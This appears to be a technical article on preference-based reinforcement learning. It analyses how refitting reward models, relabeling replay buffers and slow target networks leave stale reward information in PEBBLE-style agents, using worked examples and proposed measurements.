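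Normalizing removes the arbitrary drift but adds a smaller, more predictable one, because μ and σ depend on which clips are in the set. If new clips show much better play and raise the mean by 0.3 standard deviations, the normalized reward of every older step falls by 0.015, even when the network's raw output for that step is unchanged. At γ = 0.99, this lowers every value by 1.5.

Ibarz and colleagues also add a penalty proportional to the square of the predicted rewards. Unlike the preference loss, this penalty depends on the offset and scale of the rewards. It is lowest when the rewards average zero and grows with their size, so it counteracts drift in both during the refit.

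PEBBLE uses a tanh to keep each step's reward between −1 and 1, so the discounted sum of rewards stays between −100 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and no refit can change a step's reward by more than 2. This prevents runaway growth, but the rewards can still shift or stretch within those limits. With 50-step segments, an average difference of 0.1 per step adds up to 5, which gives a predicted probability of 0.993, so the model can predict a preference with near-certainty using a small part of its range. Meta-world segments are only 10 steps long, so the same probability takes a difference of 0.5 per step. If the rewards keep growing, they eventually crowd together near −1 and 1, and the model no longer distinguishes well between a good step and a very good one.

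An ensemble reduces a different kind of change, the noise from refitting. If the errors of three reward networks were independent, averaging their predictions would cut the standard deviation of the noise by about 42%. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because the networks learn from the same or overlapping comparisons and are likely to share some errors. A network with unusually large outputs would dominate a plain average, so Christiano and colleagues normalized each network's rewards before averaging them. The tanh in PEBBLE also limits how much any one network can contribute.

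### Measuring the change

Metcalf and colleagues measured how much the rewards change between updates while testing REED, a method that trains part of the reward network to predict what happens after an action. This prediction task needs no human labels, so the network can train on every transition in the buffer, including the many that no rater has compared. With 50 comparisons of 50-step segments, the compared segments contain at most 5,000 steps.

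For each transition in the buffer, the REED paper computed the variance of its predicted reward across successive updates of the reward model. It compared PEBBLE with and without REED on the walker and the four-legged Quadruped, using ten random seeds, several feedback budgets and six types of scripted rater. Rewards were more stable with REED when there were few comparisons, but there was little difference with 500 or more. The paper concluded that stability partly explains why REED leads to better policies.

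The performance figures suggest that the explanation is indeed only partial. Metcalf and colleagues report average returns during training as a fraction of those from soft actor-critic with the true reward:

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |

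On the Walker, REED's advantage shrinks with the difference in stability, as one would expect if stability were the cause. On the Quadruped, the advantage doubles from 0.27 to 0.54 at a budget where the two methods' rewards vary by similar amounts. Most of that advantage must have another cause, most likely a more accurate reward.

The variance also can't show why the rewards changed. It rises whether the offset shifts harmlessly or the model reverses which of two steps is better, and a model that always predicted zero would have a perfect score of zero. Refitting several times on the same comparisons with different random seeds would measure the noise. Normalizing each version's rewards over the same fixed set of transitions before computing the variance would remove differences in offset and scale. The change left after accounting for both would be a better estimate of what the new comparisons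 contributed.

### Old judgments in a current model

PEBBLE refits its reward model on all the comparisons so far. This is sensible if the rater's standards are constant, because old comparisons are then as valid as new ones. But if the rater has changed their mind, relabeling gives every transition a reward from the latest model, which still partly reflects the rater's old standards.

Suppose the walker's rater prefers a slow, steady gait for five sessions and a fast, less steady one for the next five, and that every session compares the two gaits equally often. After the sixth session, only one in six of the relevant labels favors the fast gait, so the best-fitting model gives it a probability of about 0.17 of being preferred. After the tenth and last session, the labels are evenly split, so the model rates the two gaits equally. The model never favors the fast gait, even though PEBBLE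 has relabeled the whole buffer five times since the rater's preference changed. The labels would conflict less if the later clips showed different states, because the model could then fit both sets.

Most experiments can't reveal this problem because they replace the rater with a script that applies one true reward throughout. One of the scripted raters that Metcalf and colleagues used is a partial exception, because it declares a tie when two clips differ by less than 0.5% of the agent's recent average return. That threshold rises as the agent improves, so a pair that once produced a clear preference could later count as a tie.

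One remedy is to discard old comparisons. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, out of 5,500 in a full run, to give enough weight to new labels, which may come from different situations. Doing this would also remove old opinions from the training data, but the model may lose information that is still true. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) used few comparisons to adapt robots that could already do a task to a user's preferred style. With earlier methods, the updated reward model fitted the new preferences so closely that the robot could no longer do the original task. *FLoRA* kept the original reward model and added a small number of parameters to represent the change in style.

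How often raters change their minds during training is less clear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes human preferences as constantly drifting, whereas reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for such drift in scores that 50 people gave agents in real time, for five or ten minutes per game. They suspected that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to reach the goal. In two of the three games, the same person often gave very different scores to similar behavior. That fits their hypothesis, but careless or inconsistent scoring would produce the same pattern, and their plots don't show how scores change over time.

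To address this, they convert scores into preferences only within windows of ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds. If a person becomes stricter and lowers every score in a window by 0.3, the preferences stay the same, just as a constant offset cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. But if the person comes to prefer a different behavior, the dataset will contain contradictory comparisons from early and late windows.

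Other recent work studies changing preferences in systems that store what they learn in different ways. *PEARL* (2026) studies a recommender whose users may reverse their tastes, and directs exploration toward predictions that are confident but wrong. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys agents that adapt by reading past experience, and warns that a trajectory that was optimal before the reward changed can mislead the agent afterward. The assistant in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps an explicit memory of a user's preferences, so it can replace an outdated entry, such as a former favorite drink, without changing the others. A reward network has no separate entry for each preference. PEBBLE's closest equivalent to such a memory is its preference dataset. Someone who knew which comparisons were out of date could delete them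 and refit the model, and relabeling would then apply the corrected rewards to every stored transition.

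## What happens if the old reward labels are kept?

Without relabeling, every transition keeps the reward it had when it entered the buffer. After several refits, the buffer contains labels from several versions of the reward model, and the critic trains on all of them.

### The critic fits an average

Suppose the buffer contains two copies of a step in which the walker stands still. An earlier reward model labeled one copy 0.6, and the current model labeled the other 0.1. The critic has one estimate, Q(s,a), for both. Its squared-error loss is smallest at the mean of the targets, so the critic learns as if the reward were 0.35.

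More generally, let w_k(s,a) be the fraction of stored transitions with state s and action a that have a label from version k of the reward model. The critic then learns the value of this reward:

r̃(s,a) = w₁(s,a) r̂₁(s,a) + w₂(s,a) r̂₂(s,a) + …

The walker almost never repeats a state exactly, but a neural network tends to give similar states similar values, so it averages over neighboring transitions in much the same way.

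The weights depend on the state and action, so the average can rank two behaviors in the opposite order from the current model:

| Behavior | Reward from earlier model | Reward from current model | Share of labels from earlier model | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.55 |
| Shuffling forward | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.48 |

Under the current reward model, with γ = 0.99, standing forever is worth 10 and shuffling forever is worth 50. The critic trained on mixed labels learns values of 55 and 48, so the policy favors standing. If each reward model had supplied half the labels for each behavior, the critic would learn 35 and 40, and the policy would favor shuffling.

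This error tends to correct itself. The critic overrates standing, so the agent stands more often, and each new step of standing gets a label of 0.1. If the buffer holds 10,000 standing transitions, about 1,840 more would bring their average label below 0.48, which takes roughly two episodes. The opposite error, where old labels make a good behavior look bad, can last much longer because the agent avoids that behavior and collects few new labels that could raise the average.

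Mixing old and new labels can also make a harmless offset harmful. Suppose a refit lowers every reward by 0.2, but only new transitions get the lower rewards. A state with only old labels then looks 0.2 per step better than an equally good state with only new labels, even though the old and new reward models agree on every comparison.

Prioritized replay can give stale labels disproportionate influence. It draws each transition with a probability proportional to a power of the critic's error (*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose 10% of the labels for standing are stale and equal 0.6, while the rest equal 0.1. With uniform sampling, the critic learns an average reward of 0.15. With a power of 1 and no correction for the uneven sampling, it learns 0.225, as if a quarter of the labels were stale.

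Averaging several versions of the reward model, as in an ensemble, would cancel some of the noise from refitting, whereas relabeling gives the whole buffer the errors of the newest model. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for agents that learn skills without a task reward, where recomputing the skill label of each stored trajectory removes noise from the labels but can introduce bias. However, a buffer that mixes labels from different versions averages them poorly, because the weights depend on where the agent went and the older models learned from fewer comparisons. To get an average, the whole buffer could be relabeled with the mean of the last few models.

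### How many labels are out of date?

If a buffer holds 500,000 transitions when the reward model changes and the next update comes 20,000 steps later, the share of labels from the current model rises from zero to about 3.8% (20,000 out of 520,000) between the two updates. The average over that interval is about 1.9%, so a batch of 1,024 transitions contains about 20 current labels.

Without relabeling, the share of labels that are current rises once the feedback sessions stop, at about step 190,000 for PEBBLE's walker. By step 500,000, 62% of the labels would be current. The other 38% would stay in the buffer until it reached its capacity of a million transitions and began to discard its oldest entries.

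These stale labels aren't spread evenly over the states. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a method for learning from expert demonstrations, describes a replay buffer as a mixture of the distributions of all the policies so far. If each reward model was in use for the same number of steps, the weights in the average are

w_k(s,a) = d_k(s,a) / ( d₁(s,a) + d₂(s,a) + … )

where d_k(s,a) is how often the agent visited that state and action while version k was current. A state that only early policies visited therefore has only early labels.

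For the walker, these are mostly states in which it is falling or lying on the floor. Later policies rarely fall, so they add few new labels there, and the remaining labels come from the reward models trained on the least feedback. Those labels still affect how the walker moves later in training. The critic estimates the value of an unsteady stride partly from the value of the fall that may follow, so an outdated reward for lying on the floor can cause the critic to overestimate or underestimate the risk of a fast gait.

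### PEBBLE's relabeling ablation

Lee and colleagues tested relabeling on Quadruped-walk, with 1,400 comparisons from a scripted rater and ten runs of each version of the method. They started without relabeling or the exploration phase, then added the two in steps. They report the mean and standard deviation across runs as learning curves, without a table of scores.

They report that relabeling significantly improved performance, and that adding the exploration phase made learning faster and raised final performance further. They don't quantify either gain or report a statistical test. Still, the result fits the averaging argument's prediction for a task in which the reward changes often, as it did over the Quadruped's 20 feedback sessions.

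A result on the Quadruped may not carry over to easier tasks. When Lee and colleagues compared ways of selecting queries, the choice mattered on the Quadruped but brought no extra gains on the Walker or the Cheetah. They published no equivalent test of relabeling on those two tasks.

The ablation's result combines the direct effect of correct labels on the critic with an indirect effect on later reward models. A better critic produces a better policy, which generates better clips for the rater, and these can improve the next reward model. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could record the sequence of reward models from one run and use it to train two agents, one with relabeling and one without.

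The comparison with Preference PPO, the paper's on-policy version of the 2017 method, can't show the effect of relabeling because Preference PPO also avoids stale labels. A test of relabeling needs an off-policy agent that keeps the old labels.

The two methods differed in their feedback schedules as well as in exploration and query selection. With its larger budget of 2,100 comparisons, Preference PPO had 30 sessions on the walker, while PEBBLE had ten. On most of the Meta-world tasks, Preference PPO received 256 comparisons every 2,400 steps and PEBBLE received 64. PEBBLE's better results support the method as a whole but don't show how much relabeling contributed.

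### What if only some labels stay frozen?

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested a milder case. Their method, SDP, labels 50,000 transitions from a random policy with zero, the lowest reward in the task. It trains the reward model on these labels before any human feedback arrives and adds the transitions to the agent's buffer. When the reward model is later updated, SDP normally replaces the zeros with the model's predictions.

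In the ablation on Walker-walk, the zeros stayed in place for the whole run. The scripted rater gave each clip a numerical score instead of comparing two clips. Performance was worse with the frozen labels. Muslimani and Taylor also report this result as a learning curve, without a final score for the frozen version. In their main experiments with this kind of feedback, the full method averaged 931 on Walker-walk, and the same algorithm without SDP averaged 363.

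They suggest that the false zeros kept biasing the agent, whereas relabeling could reduce the bias over time. A noticeable effect is a little surprising, because they also found that a random policy's true rewards were close to zero. One possible reason is the number of frozen labels, which made up half the buffer after the agent had taken 50,000 steps of its own and would still make up about 9% after 500,000. Some of the transitions with frozen labels may also resemble useful early steps, such as starting to get up, for which the learned reward is higher.

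The frozen labels in the SDP experiment were all the same constant, and the agent's other transitions still got new labels. In PEBBLE without relabeling, the entire buffer is a mixture of old predictions. So the SDP result supports refreshing old labels, but we can't use it to estimate how much PEBBLE's mixture would hurt learning.

Muslimani and Taylor also tried putting the zeros in the buffer without first training the reward model on them. The agent then scored about 104 on Walker-walk, roughly a quarter of the full method's score. This doesn't measure how much frozen labels hurt performance, because the test removed that initial training rather than the relabeling.

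Relabeling can't correct every false label. SDP failed on Cheetah-run when it assigned zero reward to transitions from a fully trained agent. The reward model had learned from those zeros, so its new labels could repeat the mistake.

### A smaller effect in 2026

*LEMUR* (2026) includes a more recent ablation, with preferences from several teachers who have conflicting objectives. Each stored transition has a vector of rewards, and relabeling recomputes the vector with the current reward models. On MO-Cheetah, a version of the running task with two objectives, removing relabeling alone lowered performance only modestly. Removing the method's shared replay buffer lowered it the most.

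The paper concludes that relabeling stabilizes learning when rewards change. A modest drop in returns when the old labels are kept is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that instability caused the drop, because slower learning from outdated labels would also lower returns.

It isn't clear why the effect was smaller than the "large gains" that Lee and colleagues describe. The tasks and algorithms differ, and the rewards may also have changed by different amounts. If two reward models give almost the same rewards, their average is close to either one, so keeping old labels does little harm. Neither ablation includes a measure of how far the stored labels were from the current predictions, which would make the results easier to compare.

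This is little evidence for such a common technique. The three ablations cover one task each, and only two of them use preferences. Most later work adds no evidence because every method in the comparison already relabels, as in *PRIMT*.

Other researchers have also chosen to recompute stored rewards, based on practical experience. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) relabels two buffers at every update because their rewards come from earlier, inaccurate models. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) uses a learned exploration reward instead of human preferences. It describes off-policy learning as "very tricky" when predictions from different stages of training are mixed, and it recomputes the rewards whenever it draws a batch. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* also recomputes rewards for each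 batch, using a network that distinguishes the agent's behavior from an expert's.

### Discarding old experience instead

A short buffer gets rid of old labels by discarding the transitions along with them. For a full buffer that always keeps the latest transitions, with 20,000 steps between updates, the share of current labels would be:

| Buffer size | Just before the next update | Average between updates |
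|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 10% |
| 500,000 | 4% | 2% |

Just after the reward model is updated, every label in the buffer is out of date, even if the buffer holds only 20,000 transitions. Most labels will be current most of the time only if the buffer holds far fewer transitions than the agent collects between updates. Emptying the buffer at every update would keep all the labels current, but the agent would have almost nothing to train on just after each one.

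A small buffer also concentrates training on fewer transitions. With batches of 1,024 and one gradient step per time step, the algorithm draws each transition about 1,024 times before discarding it, whatever the buffer's size. If the buffer holds 5,000 transitions instead of 500,000, those draws happen within 5,000 steps instead of 500,000, and the critic can easily overfit to a few recent episodes.

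*ArCHer* (2024) found signs of this when it trained language-model agents on a guessing game. Learning was unstable when the buffer held just the latest 48 attempts, probably because of overfitting. Larger buffers made learning more stable, but beyond a certain size, more data made no meaningful difference. The experiment had no reward model refitted to preferences, so it shows the drawback of a short buffer but not the possible benefit of fresher labels.

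*Endpoint Replay* (2026) notes that most popular off-policy algorithms keep a million transitions, while work on continual learning has tried smaller buffers to limit the effect of changes in the task. It adds that old data helps prevent forgetting and is critical when exploration is hard. In preference-based learning, only the rewards go out of date, so there is less reason to discard transitions.

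Old experience may matter less if the agent can replace it quickly. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a language model to write reward code for a racing game. It tested five reward functions with and without a second buffer of data from the previous round. The extra data could help considerably early in training, but the policies ended up behaving similarly. This comparison tested the effect of having the old data, so it doesn't show how outdated labels would have affected training.

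On-policy training takes this approach furthest by discarding the data after a few updates. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), it is the usual choice for language models, despite using data inefficiently, because generating new text takes relatively little compute. For the walker, replacing 500,000 discarded transitions would take about 500 episodes, while relabeling them takes 500,000 predictions from a small network.

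## How much old value stays in the critic after relabeling?

Relabeling corrects every stored reward at once, but the critic's estimates change only through training, so they lag behind. Suppose an agent stands at a fork between two paths, A and B, each five steps long, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the old reward model, the last step of A earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. The critic has converged, so its estimate is 1 for the last step of A, 0.9 for the step before it, and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 for the first step. Its estimate for every step of B is 0.

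The rater then starts to prefer the end of B. The refitted model gives a reward of 1 to the last step of B and 0 to all other steps, and the algorithm relabels the whole buffer. In each training sweep that follows, the critic replaces all its estimates with Bellman targets computed from the previous sweep's estimates.

| Sweeps since relabeling | A, step 1 | A, step 2 | A, step 3 | A, step 4 | A, step 5 | B, step 1 |
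|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.656 |

At the fork, the agent compares the estimated values of the first steps of A and B. For the first four sweeps, A's estimate stays 0.656 higher, as it was before the refit, although every stored reward already favors B. The fifth sweep corrects both estimates.

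The first four steps of A never earned a reward under either model, so their value came only from leading to the fifth. After relabeling removes the fifth step's reward, the critic keeps the old value of each earlier step until the backups reach it. The first step is furthest from the reward, so its old value lasts longest. In this example, it is also the only step where the agent makes a choice.

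The order of the updates also matters. If the critic updated the last step of A first and immediately used each new estimate to update the step before it, a single backward sweep would correct the whole path, but batches from a replay buffer are sampled in random order.

### The general formula

For any fixed policy, let P be the matrix of probabilities that one state–action pair leads to another. Multiplying P by a list of values gives, for each pair, the average value of the next one. If r′ is the list of new rewards, one sweep turns Q_old into r′ + γPQ_old. A second sweep turns that into r′ + γPr′ + γ²P²Q_old. After k sweeps,

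Q_k = r′ + γPr′ + … + γ^(k−1) P^(k−1) r′ + γ^k P^k Q_old

The terms in r′ are the new rewards over the next k steps. The last term is the old critic's value estimate for the state the agent reaches after those k steps. The critic's estimate therefore reflects the new reward model for the next k steps and the old one for all later steps.

Letting k grow without limit gives the correct value Q′, and subtracting it leaves the error:

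Q_k − Q′ = γ^k P^k (Q_old − Q′)

On the first step of A, the last term after four sweeps is 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.656. After five sweeps it is zero, because the path has ended and the old critic's estimate no longer contributes. The simulated walker's episodes don't end when it falls, so the old value shrinks but never disappears. If the old estimates are wrong by the same amount everywhere, each backup multiplies the error by γ. At γ = 0.99, the error halves in about 69 backups and falls to 1% of its original size in about 458.

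In the rest of this section, the "correct" value is the one the critic should have if the newest reward model never changes again. PEBBLE's Bellman target also treats the current reward model as permanent. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) defines value differently. There, the value at time t includes each later reward as it will be when the agent receives it, so a change next week already affects the value today. An agent can't compute that value when the change depends on comparisons that nobody has made yet.

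### Which errors fade fastest

The formula contains P as well as γ, so errors that differ between states can fade much faster than a uniform error. Suppose the critic overrates some postures and underrates others. If the walker passes through both kinds within a few steps, the averaging in the Bellman target largely cancels the errors.

Each eigenvalue λ of P measures how fast this happens for one pattern of errors. Averaging over the next step with P multiplies every error in the pattern by λ. For a uniform error, λ is 1, because averaging equal numbers doesn't change them. For a pattern with λ = 0.9, the expected error is 90% of its present size after one step and 35% after ten.

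λ is large for differences in the critic's error between situations that the agent rarely moves between. Suppose the walker falls with probability 0.01 per step while walking and gets up with probability 0.02 per step while on the floor. The difference between the critic's average errors for walking and for lying down then has λ = 1 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.97. If falling and getting up were each one-tenth as likely, λ would be 0.997.

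A uniform error is the slowest to fade but does the least direct harm, since adding a constant to every value leaves the policy unchanged. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) removes this uniform part before measuring the critic's error. Its bound on the remaining error grows with the total change in rewards, which is the sum, over time steps, of the largest change for any state and action. For PEBBLE, that total would stay constant between sessions and rise by at most 2 at each refit. The total is a coarse measure because a harmless offset of 0.05 adds as much to it as a change of 0.05 that changes which of two actions is better.

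### The effect of a slow target network

A real critic doesn't perform full sweeps, and it takes its next-state estimates from the target network. In PEBBLE, this network moves a fraction τ = 0.005 of the way toward the critic at every second update. *B-Pref* and *SURF* (2022), a later method built on PEBBLE's code, use the same two settings.

To calculate the effect, assume that the critic always fits its current target exactly. If e is the target network's error, the critic's error is γPe, and one target update changes e to

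(1 − τ)e + τγPe

For an error pattern with eigenvalue λ, this multiplies the error by 1 − τ(1 − γλ). The number of target updates depends on how often the critic trains. The published settings in *B-Pref* give the batch size and learning rate but not the number of gradient steps per environment step, so the figures below assume one, with a target update every two steps. They are calculations, not measurements:

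| Setup | Steps between sessions | Left at λ = 1 | Left at λ = 0.97 | Left at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, Walker | 20,000 | 61% | 14% | 0.4% |
| *B-Pref*, Quadruped | 30,000 | 47% | 5% | 0.03% |
| PEBBLE, Meta-world | 2,400 | 94% | 79% | 52% |
| *B-Pref*, Meta-world | 5,000 | 88% | 61% | 26% |

On the Walker, well over half of a uniform shift remains in the critic when the next session replaces the reward model, but almost none of an error that fades within a few steps remains. On Meta-world, half of even the fast-fading error remains, because there are only 1,200 target updates between sessions, equivalent to about six full sweeps. The Walker has 10,000, equivalent to about 50 sweeps (10,000 × 0.005).

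The uniform figure for the Walker is fairly sensitive to the settings. Two gradient steps per environment step would lower it from 61% to 37%, and one gradient step every two environment steps would raise it to 78%. *SURF* also lists a configuration with τ = 0.01 and, on the Cheetah and the Quadruped, three-step returns. With the other Walker settings unchanged, τ = 0.01 alone would lower the figure to 37%, three-step returns alone would lower it to 23%, and both together would lower it to about 5%.

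With PEBBLE's target network, the old value of path A's first step falls gradually while the new value of path B's first step rises, and the two cross after about 1,470 environment steps. For paths of 50 steps, they cross after about 19,500, almost the whole interval between two Walker sessions. Within the 2,400 steps between Meta-world sessions, the agent's preference would switch only on paths of seven steps or fewer. The discount factor doesn't affect these times because it reduces both values equally. However, a path with a single reward at the end is an unfavorable case, because a learned reward model scores every step and a refit usually changes some rewards near the choice as well as those far away.

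### What accumulates over several sessions

Relabeling stops the buffer from mixing rewards from several reward models, but the critic's estimates still mix them because the reward model is refit before the critic has fully adjusted to the previous refit. On Walker, just before a new session, 39% of the uniform part of the value reflects the current reward model, 24% the previous one, 14% the one before that, and so on. On Meta-world, only about 6% reflects the current model.

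The size of the critic's remaining error depends on whether successive reward changes cancel. Suppose every Meta-world refit raises all rewards by 0.005 per step, which raises the correct value by 0.5 each time. The critic's estimates end up about 8 too low, which equals the change in value from 16 refits. If the shifts are the same size but have random signs, many of them cancel and the typical error is only about 1.4.

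A critic lags in the same way when the scale of the rewards changes steadily. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) trains an agent to choose causal experiments. Its rewards shrink during training to about 1/500 of their early size, while the ranking of the actions stays the same. The paper argues that a critic would therefore accumulate large errors even with frequent updates, and it trains the policy on pairwise comparisons without a critic.

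A critic that stopped learning early in training would be off by that factor of 500. For a critic that keeps learning, the error depends on how fast the rewards shrink compared with how fast its old value decays. At PEBBLE's settings, a uniform value takes about 249,000 environment steps to shrink by a factor of 500. If the rewards shrank much faster than that, the critic's estimates would be mostly old value.

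### What the calculation leaves out

Assuming an exact fit probably overstates how fast the critic corrects its old values. A real critic takes one gradient step on one batch before the next target arrives, so it lags behind a target that is itself still inaccurate. But a neural network also generalizes, so correcting the value of one stride changes the value of similar strides, including some that the backups would otherwise have reached much later. That can speed up the correction, or spread it to states where the old value was still right.

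The policy also changes while the critic is learning, which changes both P and the correct values. If a behavior central to the old policy soon disappears from the new one, errors in its estimated value stop affecting most of what the agent does. Soft actor-critic also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which the linear formula leaves out. A regular gait gives P complex eigenvalues as well as real ones, so some errors move around the gait cycle as they shrink.

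Some of these omissions make the percentages too high and others make them too low, so the percentages are rough. The comparison between Walker and Meta-world is more reliable than any single figure, because both use the same target network and it has about an eighth as much time in Meta-world.

### Old value in the policy and the optimizer

Relabeling also leaves the policy's weights unchanged. In the fork example, with a temperature α of 0.1, A is better by 0.656 before the refit, so the best policy chooses A 99.9% of the time. If the critic fully corrects both paths before the policy changes, the policy still almost always chooses A. The value at the fork is an average over the policy's actions, so it is about 0.001, leaving out the bonus for randomness, although an agent that chose B would get 0.656.

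Any step that leads to the fork then has too low a value. The critic's estimate is accurate for the current policy, which the new rewards no longer support, so the low value doesn't come from an old reward. It will rise only when the policy switches to B.

In one respect, old value is less persistent in the policy than in the critic. The actor's loss contains no earlier copy of the actor's output, so each gradient step moves the policy directly toward what the critic currently rates highly. Once the critic is right, the policy needs only enough gradient steps to catch up. Until it does, though, the policy still determines what the agent does. An agent that still walks down A adds more transitions from A to the buffer and few from B, and the rater next sees its clips of A.

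The optimizer also retains information about the old rewards. Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE's agent with Adam, which keeps two running averages for each network weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Adam uses the first to set the direction of each step and divides by the square root of the second to keep large gradients from causing very large steps.

At the settings in *B-Pref*, each update reduces the weight of older gradients in the gradient average by 10%. After 44 updates, only 1% of the average predates the refit, so outdated directions hardly matter. In the average of squared gradients, the older weight falls by only 0.1% per update and takes about 690 updates to halve. With one update per step, about 9% of that average would still predate the refit at the end of a 2,400-step Meta-world interval.

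This second average affects how the critic learns new value estimates, though it contains none itself. If a refit suddenly makes a weight's gradients ten times as large, all in the same direction, the average of squares is still small at first, so within about 20 updates Adam takes steps roughly five times their previous length. When gradients shrink after a refit, the steps stay too short for hundreds of updates or more. Old value in the critic can therefore fade at an uneven rate even if the learning rate never changes.

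### Where the buffer has no transition to correct

These delays all end eventually if the critic keeps training on every relevant transition. Suppose instead that the buffer has no transition for the third step of A. The fourth and fifth steps go to 0 as before, but the third stays at 0.81. The second step then receives a target of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 at every sweep, and the first receives 0.656. Further training keeps reproducing these values, even though the rewards are current and the only error in the targets comes from the missing transition.

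If the agent is still collecting experience, it may fill this gap itself. The first step of A looks valuable, so the agent takes it, reaches the third step and stores a new transition with a current reward. A gap on B is harder to fill because the new value can't propagate back past the missing step to the fork. The agent will then take B only by chance or because of the bonus for randomness.

For the Walker, states don't drop out of the buffer during the feedback sessions, because the buffer is still far from full. Missing actions are more common, because the walker took only one action in each stored state. The policy can produce many others, and their values depend entirely on how the network generalizes.

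An otherwise harmless reward offset can become harmful if the critic adjusts the values of only some actions. If a refit lowers every reward by 0.05, the value of every stored action should fall by 5. An action in the same state that isn't in the buffer, and whose value didn't fall, would then be overvalued by 5. The network would probably lower most uncovered values too, because the same weights produce them, but even a small part of that gap is large compared with a temperature of 0.1.

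*Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outdated transitions in the buffer from outdated information in the network's weights. The paper studies agents in environments that change without warning, and its method decays the values of randomly chosen states. One theorem covers a critic with a separate table entry for each state and action, including the case without decay. In that case, an entry that receives no updates keeps its old value, so its error is at most the original error plus the total change in the correct value since then.

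A neural network's value estimates can grow after a change instead of staying near their old level. Störck and colleagues trained a DQN agent to drive a car up a hill while the engine gradually lost power over a million steps. The critic came to drastically overestimate values near the goal. Limiting the range of the network's outputs prevented this, but penalizing large weights didn't, and a variant of DQN designed to reduce overestimation helped only partly. The researchers suspect that the cause was bootstrapping for an unusually long time. The experiment changed the engine rather than the reward, so the stored transitions themselves were out of date. The result is evidence that poorly corrected values can grow, but not that they do so with a relabeled buffer.

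### Why final scores reveal little

Preference-based experiments usually report the agent's performance at the end of training, when the critic has often had a long time to adjust to the final reward. PEBBLE's last session on the Walker comes at about step 190,000. If training continues to step 500,000, the critic gets another 155,000 target updates under a fixed reward, which reduce a uniform error to 0.04% of its size by the same calculation as before. Two agents could therefore finish with the same score even if their critics retained very different amounts of old value at step 150,000.

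*B-Pref* compares scores at convergence. On the Walker and the Quadruped, every query budget lasts ten sessions, and the largest is 2,000 queries at 200 per session. Feedback on the Quadruped ends at about step 280,000. The Meta-world budgets last 200 sessions, one every 5,000 steps, so the reward model keeps changing for about a million steps. Final scores on Meta-world are somewhat more likely to reflect old value, because the agent spends more of its training under changing rewards.

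Lee and colleagues also varied the feedback schedule while keeping the total number of queries the same. One schedule doubled the size of the first sessions and reduced later ones, and another started with sessions half the usual size and increased them. Neither brought a big gain in most environments. The schedules changed the number of queries per session but not the time between sessions, so this result doesn't show whether the critic had enough time.

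Their check on the learned reward is limited in a similar way, because it doesn't include the critic's estimates. They plotted the reward model's predictions against the true reward while a trained policy ran, and found the two reasonably well aligned. This is good evidence that the reward model was reasonably accurate at the end of training, but a critic can still be wrong under an accurate reward model, as on the first step of A.

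Old value in the critic could still affect the final score indirectly. If it delays the agent in finding a better gait, the rater sees worse clips, and all the queries may be used up before the critic recovers, which could leave the final reward model worse. But a reward model can end up worse for many reasons, so the score alone can't show that old value was the cause.

### A direct test

To measure old value directly, an experimenter could compare the agent's critic with one trained from scratch on the same relabeled buffer. The procedure would begin by saving a copy of the critic just before a refit, as Q_old. At some point after relabeling, the experimenter would save the agent's current critic, Q_now, and freeze the buffer and the policy. A new critic with random initial weights would then train on that buffer, with the frozen policy supplying the next actions, until its estimates stopped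 changing. Call the result Q_new. Over a fixed set of states and actions, the fraction of old value left is

f = Σ (Q_now − Q_new)(Q_old − Q_new) / Σ (Q_old − Q_new)²

f is 1 if the current critic is identical to the old one and 0 if it matches the new one. Subtracting the average from each difference before computing f would remove uniform shifts.

The two-path example shows why f isn't enough on its own. After four sweeps, only the first step of each path still has the wrong value, so f over all ten steps is about 0.13, but the agent still chooses the wrong path. The experimenter should also count how often the two critics disagree about the best action, especially in states where the choice has large consequences.

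A gap between the old and new critics means little unless it is larger than the gap between two new critics trained with different random seeds. A new critic can also be wrong where the buffer has little data. In a simulator, the experimenter can check this by running the frozen policy from a sample of states and adding up the rewards that the current model predicts, which gives the correct value without bootstrapping.

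The new critic's value estimates start near zero, so if the correct values are around 60, its initial error is about 60 everywhere, which may be far larger than the old critic's. With PEBBLE's slow target network, reducing this error to 1% of its initial size would take about 184,000 gradient steps, almost as many as the agent takes during the whole feedback phase. A faster target network would reduce the number of steps, and should be safer here than in a live run because the buffer and policy are frozen.

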